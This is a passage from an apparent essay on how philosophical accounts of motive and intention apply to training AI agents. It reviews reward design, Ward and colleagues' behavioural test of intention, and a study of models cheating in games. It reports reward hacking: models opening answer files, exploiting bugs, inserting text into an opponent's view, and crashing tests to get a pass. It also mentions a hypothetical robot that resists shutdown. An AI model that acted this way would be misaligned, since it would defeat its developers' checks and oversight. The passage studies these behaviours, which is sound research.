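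In the original shirt example, dividing and the ten-dollar rule were equally accurate, and one update made each 4.4 percentage points more likely. If the policy changed by as much on shirts with other prices, the extra dividing would produce 4.4 more correct answers per hundred, while the extra use of the ten-dollar rule would produce almost none.

This argument rests on how training works, not on experiments. It doesn't refute the accounts of moral worth, which answer a different question. In Arpaly's imaginary world, the grocer earns no praise no matter how long he trades fairly. But a developer training a pricing agent for that world would have no reason to withhold the reward, because the profit motive would keep producing fair prices.

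In real markets, fair prices are not always the most profitable. Kant says that without a moral motive, right action is "only contingent and precarious". Suppose a developer trains two pricing agents, one that aims to be fair and one that aims to make money, in a town where customers can easily compare shops. Both charge fair prices and earn the same reward. The developer then moves them to a resort with one shop and new tourists every week, and the agent that aims to make money starts overcharging. Motives therefore matter in training because they predict what a model will do in new situations.

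The objection is right about motives, but its reason for caring about them is forward-looking. Isserow treats what people would do elsewhere as evidence of their motives. A developer reasons in the opposite direction, from evidence about a model's motives to what it will probably do elsewhere. If the developer can include the resort in training, an outcome reward that penalises overcharging will separate the two agents without anyone identifying their motives. Motives matter most for situations that training can't include. Kutasov and colleagues' work with reasoned advice is some evidence that teaching reasons helps in those situations.

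### Raising the cost of helping

To learn a model's motives, a developer needs evidence beyond what the model writes about them. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, propose making a good act harder and measuring how long the agent keeps doing it. They compare this to finding out why someone volunteers at a charity. A volunteer who came to impress a date may stop helping once the date works elsewhere, or when the shifts get longer. Animal researchers use a similar method, increasing the work required for each reward until the animal gives up.

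Persistence alone doesn't show a moral motive, because some agents persist at everything. Mao and colleagues therefore set two conditions for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. The first agent must be less sensitive to cost than the second when the act is morally relevant, and it must still respond sensibly to cost when the act is morally neutral.

They tested the idea in a simulated world with two agents and two kinds of fruit. The tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and could eat both kinds, but couldn't tell them apart. The short agent could eat only yellow fruit and reach only shrubs, where its attempts to pick fruit succeeded 30 percent of the time. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

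To make the tall agent give up more when it helped, the researchers put a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent could eat either kind, so it had no need to cross, and it couldn't eat on the way. They trained the agents with deserts of up to 15 units and tested them with deserts of up to 20. The agents' networks didn't change during testing, but each agent had a memory that let it adapt to the world it was in.

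The tall agent's reward at each step was

fruit reward − β × (its recent total − the short agent's recent total),

with no deduction when it was level or behind. If the recent totals were 10 and 4, for example, the deduction would be 4.5 with β at 0.75 and 1.5 with β at 0.25. The short agent's reward depended only on its own fruit.

Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, with β set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. As the desert grew, the 0.75 agent consistently helped more than the 0.5 agent. The 0.25 agent stopped helping once it required a greater sacrifice.

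This is the pattern the researchers predicted, but they say they can't yet draw conclusions about the agents' moral cognition. They didn't test a morally neutral behaviour, so the agents that kept helping may simply have been inflexible. They also doubt that the tall agents would notice and change their behaviour if the short agent were gone. With only one agent for each value of β, some of the variation could have come from chance differences in training.

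The reward formula raises another problem. A higher β increases the penalty for staying ahead, so we would expect an agent with a higher β to cross a wider desert to help. Crossing may also reduce its total reward by less, because going without fruit tends to narrow the gap between the two agents. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with a stronger incentive to help can keep helping when it has to give up more, which would also be true if the incentive were selfish.

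Adding the neutral test wouldn't fully solve this. A grocer whose whole business depended on his reputation would keep his prices fair even when that was expensive, and still respond normally to other costs. To tell him from an honest grocer, a tester would have to remove the profit from fair dealing, for example by sending in a customer who is leaving town that day and will never tell anyone the price.

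## The climber who lets go: when a result counts as intended

Knowing what an agent wanted doesn't settle whether it brought about the result intentionally. The philosopher Donald Davidson showed this with a climber who holds another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the result he wished for, but Davidson writes that "he never chose to loosen his hold" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*).

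In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a third case, a man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

These cases are a problem for Davidson's own theory, on which people act for a reason when a belief and a desire that make sense of the act also cause it. He had a good argument for including causes. Suppose Larry, who would like both a haircut and a soda, goes to a barber who also sells cream soda. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so his actual reason must be the one that made him go. But the climber case shows that the desire also has to cause the act in the right way. Philosophers call it causal deviance when a desire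 causes the act in the wrong way.

Something similar could happen in training. Suppose a coding agent tries to fix a bug, but its fix contains a typo that crashes the test program, which then reports a pass. The agent was trying to get a pass and caused one, much as the man with the gun caused the death he wanted. An outcome reward gives the agent full marks, and the update makes the typo more likely.

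### Following the plan

The philosophers Alfred Mele and Paul Moser offer one repair: roughly, a further effect of an act counts as intentional only if it happens according to the agent's plan. The man with the gun had no plan involving pigs, and the nephew had not planned to use his car.

However, hardly anything goes exactly to plan. Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* discusses a footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand and still goes in. The footballer scored intentionally, although the ball didn't take the path he expected. Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's proposal to ask whether the agent would have acted differently if he had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer would have taken the same shot. The answer is less clear for the man with the gun, who might have fired even more willingly if he had known that the pigs would kill his target.

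Requiring the result to match a plan doesn't solve the climber case either. He could decide to loosen his grip, and the decision could make his hands shake until he let go. The result would match his plan, but he still wouldn't have carried it out.

### Skill and control

The climber lacks control. If he had been carrying out a decision to let go, he would have done it differently if the rope were sticky, and he would have stopped if he noticed that the rope was latched to his hips. His trembling hands don't respond to either. Keil objects that "control" itself describes what agents do, so a theory that tries to explain action by ordinary causes can't simply assume it.

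Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, tries to answer this objection by defining control in terms of success rates. His example is Frankie, a terrible baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. To measure Frankie's control, we vary the situation slightly, making the ball a little faster or his muscles a little more tired, and count how often he succeeds. If a darts player hits the bullseye in 11 out of 100 varied attempts, his control over hitting it is 0.11. He may have more control over an easier result, such as landing within an inch of the bullseye, which he manages 46 times.

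Shepherd then sets two conditions for a non-deviant success. The performance must fall within the agent's normal range, and the success must come about by the causal route that normally produces the agent's successes. The death by stampede doesn't qualify because missed shots hardly ever kill people that way. Ordinary judgements about intention follow a related pattern. In *Luck and Intentional Action*, Quillien proposes that people call an act intentional when the agent's desire was a strong cause of the outcome, and that they see the desire as a weaker cause when the outcome was left to chance.

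Shepherd's conditions correctly treat the pass caused by the coding agent's typing error as luck, because the same error would rarely produce a pass on other bugs. But another agent might crash the test program on purpose every time. That agent would have excellent control, since it passes reliably and by its normal route. Developers can therefore use a control account to separate luck from skill, but not to determine whether anybody wanted the skill.

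### Davidson's doubt

Davidson despaired of spelling out "the right way". A complete list of conditions would amount to a strict law that an intentional action of a certain type occurs whenever those conditions hold. He believed that no such laws connect minds with behaviour, because too many things can interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

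Keil defends this pessimism by comparing intentions to fiction. If Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact about it. Likewise, the man with the gun had no intention of avoiding a stampede, because he never noticed the pigs. Only afterwards can he say, "I didn't mean to do it like that." Keil thinks this later judgement can be right or wrong, because the man's state of mind when he fired determined what he would have answered if someone had warned him about the pigs.

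A reward designer is in much the same position, as the fusion researchers were when their controller strained the coils. Any judgment the designer makes after seeing the result can shape only the next version of the reward.

### Two formal definitions

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply it to machines. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) represent an agent's beliefs as probabilities and its preferences as a number (a utility) for each possible outcome. On their definition, an agent intends an act if it performs the act, has at least one alternative, and expects no alternative to be better.

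This deals with both original cases. The paper argues that the climber had no alternative when his grip failed. The nephew had one, but he thought the pedestrian was almost certainly a stranger, so he would have preferred not to hit the man.

For outcomes, their definition has three conditions:

- The agent acted in order to affect that feature of the world. If the feature were already fixed as the act would leave it, some alternative would be at least as good.
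- The agent thought the outcome was possible.
- Of the possible outcomes for that feature, this was the one the agent valued most.

Sometimes an alternative becomes as good only when several features are fixed together, but the set must include only the features that are needed. The third condition covers a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation. The surgeon operated to affect whether the patient lived, but preferred survival, so the death was not intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give an agent no praise for a good outcome it didn't intend.

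Which results count as intended depends on the alternatives we consider. In one of the paper's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job pays the same but would please his parents instead. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working itself -1, so the job he takes is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, because not working would be at least as good only if he got both anyway. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because either job would have paid him the same money.

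In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this definition but find a fault in it. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the program, but the program can't influence whether this happens. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the outcome it values most.

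Their replacement is that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other act would make the other act just as good for the agent. In symbols, let a be what the agent did and b an alternative. The outcome was intended if

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of b with the outcome guaranteed.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Suppose he values the payment at 10, losing the garage and risking arrest at −3, and his regret about the car at −1. Burning the garage is then worth 6 to him, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

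| Guaranteed if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it alone | At least 6? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −1 | No |
| The insurer pays | 10 | Yes |
| Both | 9 | Yes, but the payment alone was enough |

Bob therefore intended to get the payment but not to destroy the car, although he knew he would destroy it. The definition also covers means. If lightning were certain to burn the garage down, Bob wouldn't need to light the fire, so he also intended the garage to burn. By the same reasoning, a robot that resists being switched off so that it can deliver coffee intends to resist.

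As in the earlier definition, an agent can have several reasons for acting. Suppose a coding agent assigns a value of 2 to correct code, 2 to a passed test, and −1 to doing the work. Working then has a total value of 3. If only the pass were guaranteed, doing nothing would have a value of 2, so the agent would still work. If both were guaranteed, doing nothing would have a value of 4, so the agent would not work, which means it intends both outcomes.

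Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and treat whether it acted intentionally as a separate question. Their definition can account for why the man fired his gun without fully explaining what was wrong with the way his victim died.

### Tests on a game player and on GPT-4

An observer usually can't see an AI system's beliefs or preferences, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition based on behaviour. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this definition matches the original if the system makes the best choice in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

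They applied the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

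With OpenAI's GPT-4, Ward and colleagues guaranteed the outcome by changing the prompt. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

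One result shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the explicit mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

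This is a general difficulty with language models, because the sentence that guarantees an outcome also gives the model other information. Moving a coin is a cleaner intervention. The GPT-4 tests were also demonstrations with single conversations, and the researchers counted any change in a response's meaning as a change of course. The behavioural test would count even a thermostat as intending to warm a room, since it switches off when something else provides the heat.

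### Whose intention can a reward track?

One result can involve three different intentions, because the designer has a purpose in building the system, the user has one in making a request, and the model may have an aim of its own. In the first CoinRun experiment, the designers wanted the agent to collect the coin, but the agent was heading for the end of the level. With a coding agent, the designer may want sound software, the user may want a program that works by Friday, and the model may be trying to produce whatever passes the tests.

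*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to the design of algorithms, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the designers built the algorithm as they did. This gives a sensible result for the robot arm that flipped a toy brick. If someone had guaranteed the designers a stack of bricks, they wouldn't have needed the reward they wrote, but they would still have needed it if they had been guaranteed only a flipped brick. So they intended the stacking and not the flip, and we can conclude this without deciding whether the arm intended anything.

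A reward can reflect the designer's intention only as far as the designer could write it down. It can reflect the user's intention if the grader sees the request and judges the response against it. Judging against the request matters when the same act suits one user but not another, as with the agent that looked up an existing bug fix. But users also leave things out of their requests, and their wishes can conflict with the designer's. They can also conflict with the wishes of the business that deployed the agent, as with the airline tickets.

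The model's own aim is harder to track because, as with the two pricing agents, we can't infer it from one result. Both CoinRun agents would have earned full reward on a level with the coin at the end. Training on more varied levels gave the second agent a different aim, though the reward never measured that aim.

Developers could reward a model directly for passing the guarantee test, for instance by telling a coding agent that its tests have already passed and rewarding it if it still writes correct code. This might help, but the agent could also learn to behave well whenever it sees that message, and the guarantee test would then reveal much less about its aim at other times.

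### Evidence that a model meant to cheat

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (May 2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues ask whether models that cheat do so deliberately. They gave twelve models text-based games and a simulated file system in which they had planted ways to cheat. A model could open a file containing the answer, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what its opponent saw. A program recorded each use. The average rate of cheating was 17.2 percent, with individual models ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

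They offer two kinds of evidence that the cheating was deliberate. In some of the written reasoning, models acknowledged the rules, dismissed the legitimate options and then cheated. Also, in series of ten Wordle games where the model remembered the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

A model that opens the answer file before every game is probably not doing so by accident. But the repetition doesn't show that the model knew it was doing wrong, because a model that believed the file was fair to use would also keep using it. The standard prompt told models to follow the game's rules but didn't mention the files, an ambiguity that Roth and colleagues left in on purpose. The earlier cheating was also still in the model's context, so the model may partly have been continuing that pattern.

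In the experiments that varied the instructions, telling the model to strictly follow the rules reduced cheating, and explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it further, but never to zero. Some of the cheating therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about what was allowed, and the rest needs another explanation.

For most models and games, cheating also became more common as the games got harder. We would expect this if the models cheated in order to win, since a player who can win honestly has less need to cheat. But threats had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less when told that losing would have serious consequences, which doesn't fit the idea that they were simply trying to win at any cost.

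The planted bugs provide the weakest evidence of intent. One of them let a player in Tower of Hanoi put a larger disk on a smaller one, which a confused player might do by mistake. Models triggered such bugs in 34.8 percent of trials on average, but opened the answer files in only 12.7 percent. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4, were never caught cheating in any other way. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model might trigger a bug inadvertently, and that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Ward and colleagues' test could help check for curiosity. If a model still opened the answer file after the game had recorded a win, it probably wasn't doing so to win.

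Stated reasoning can add details that behaviour doesn't show, such as whether the model had noticed a rule. It is most convincing when it predicts something an observer can check. For example, if a model writes that it needs the answer file to win, it should leave the file alone when it can win without it. Without such a check, the stated reasoning may have little to do with the model's choice, as Yu and colleagues found for some tasks.

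### The view that models have no intentions

Some authors think it is a mistake to look for intentions in a language model at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words get their meaning on a given occasion from the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the attitudes needed to form intentions. If so, a model that writes "I will cheat" has not expressed a plan. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kind of agency people attribute to them. It also notes that a model's words could refer to things in the world without the model intending them to.

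*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, a 2025 paper, argues the opposite, using a legal definition by Antony Duff. A person acts intending to bring about a result if they want it, believe the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. The definition doesn't mention planning. According to the paper, an agent that earns reward for a result could plausibly be said to want it, and training makes acts that lead to the result more likely. The paper concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far".

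An account that infers a model's desires from its reward may also attribute desires the model lacks. The first CoinRun agent earned its reward by collecting coins, but ignored a coin when it was somewhere new. Such an account would wrongly treat this agent as intending to collect coins. As Turner argued, what a developer rewards can differ from what the trained model pursues.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that the models have unified beliefs or intentions like a person's, but allows words such as "intention" for a carefully specified functional role. Ward and colleagues define such a role. Their definition requires only that a system's behaviour depends in a certain way on which outcomes are already guaranteed, and a developer can test for that without settling whether the system has a mind.
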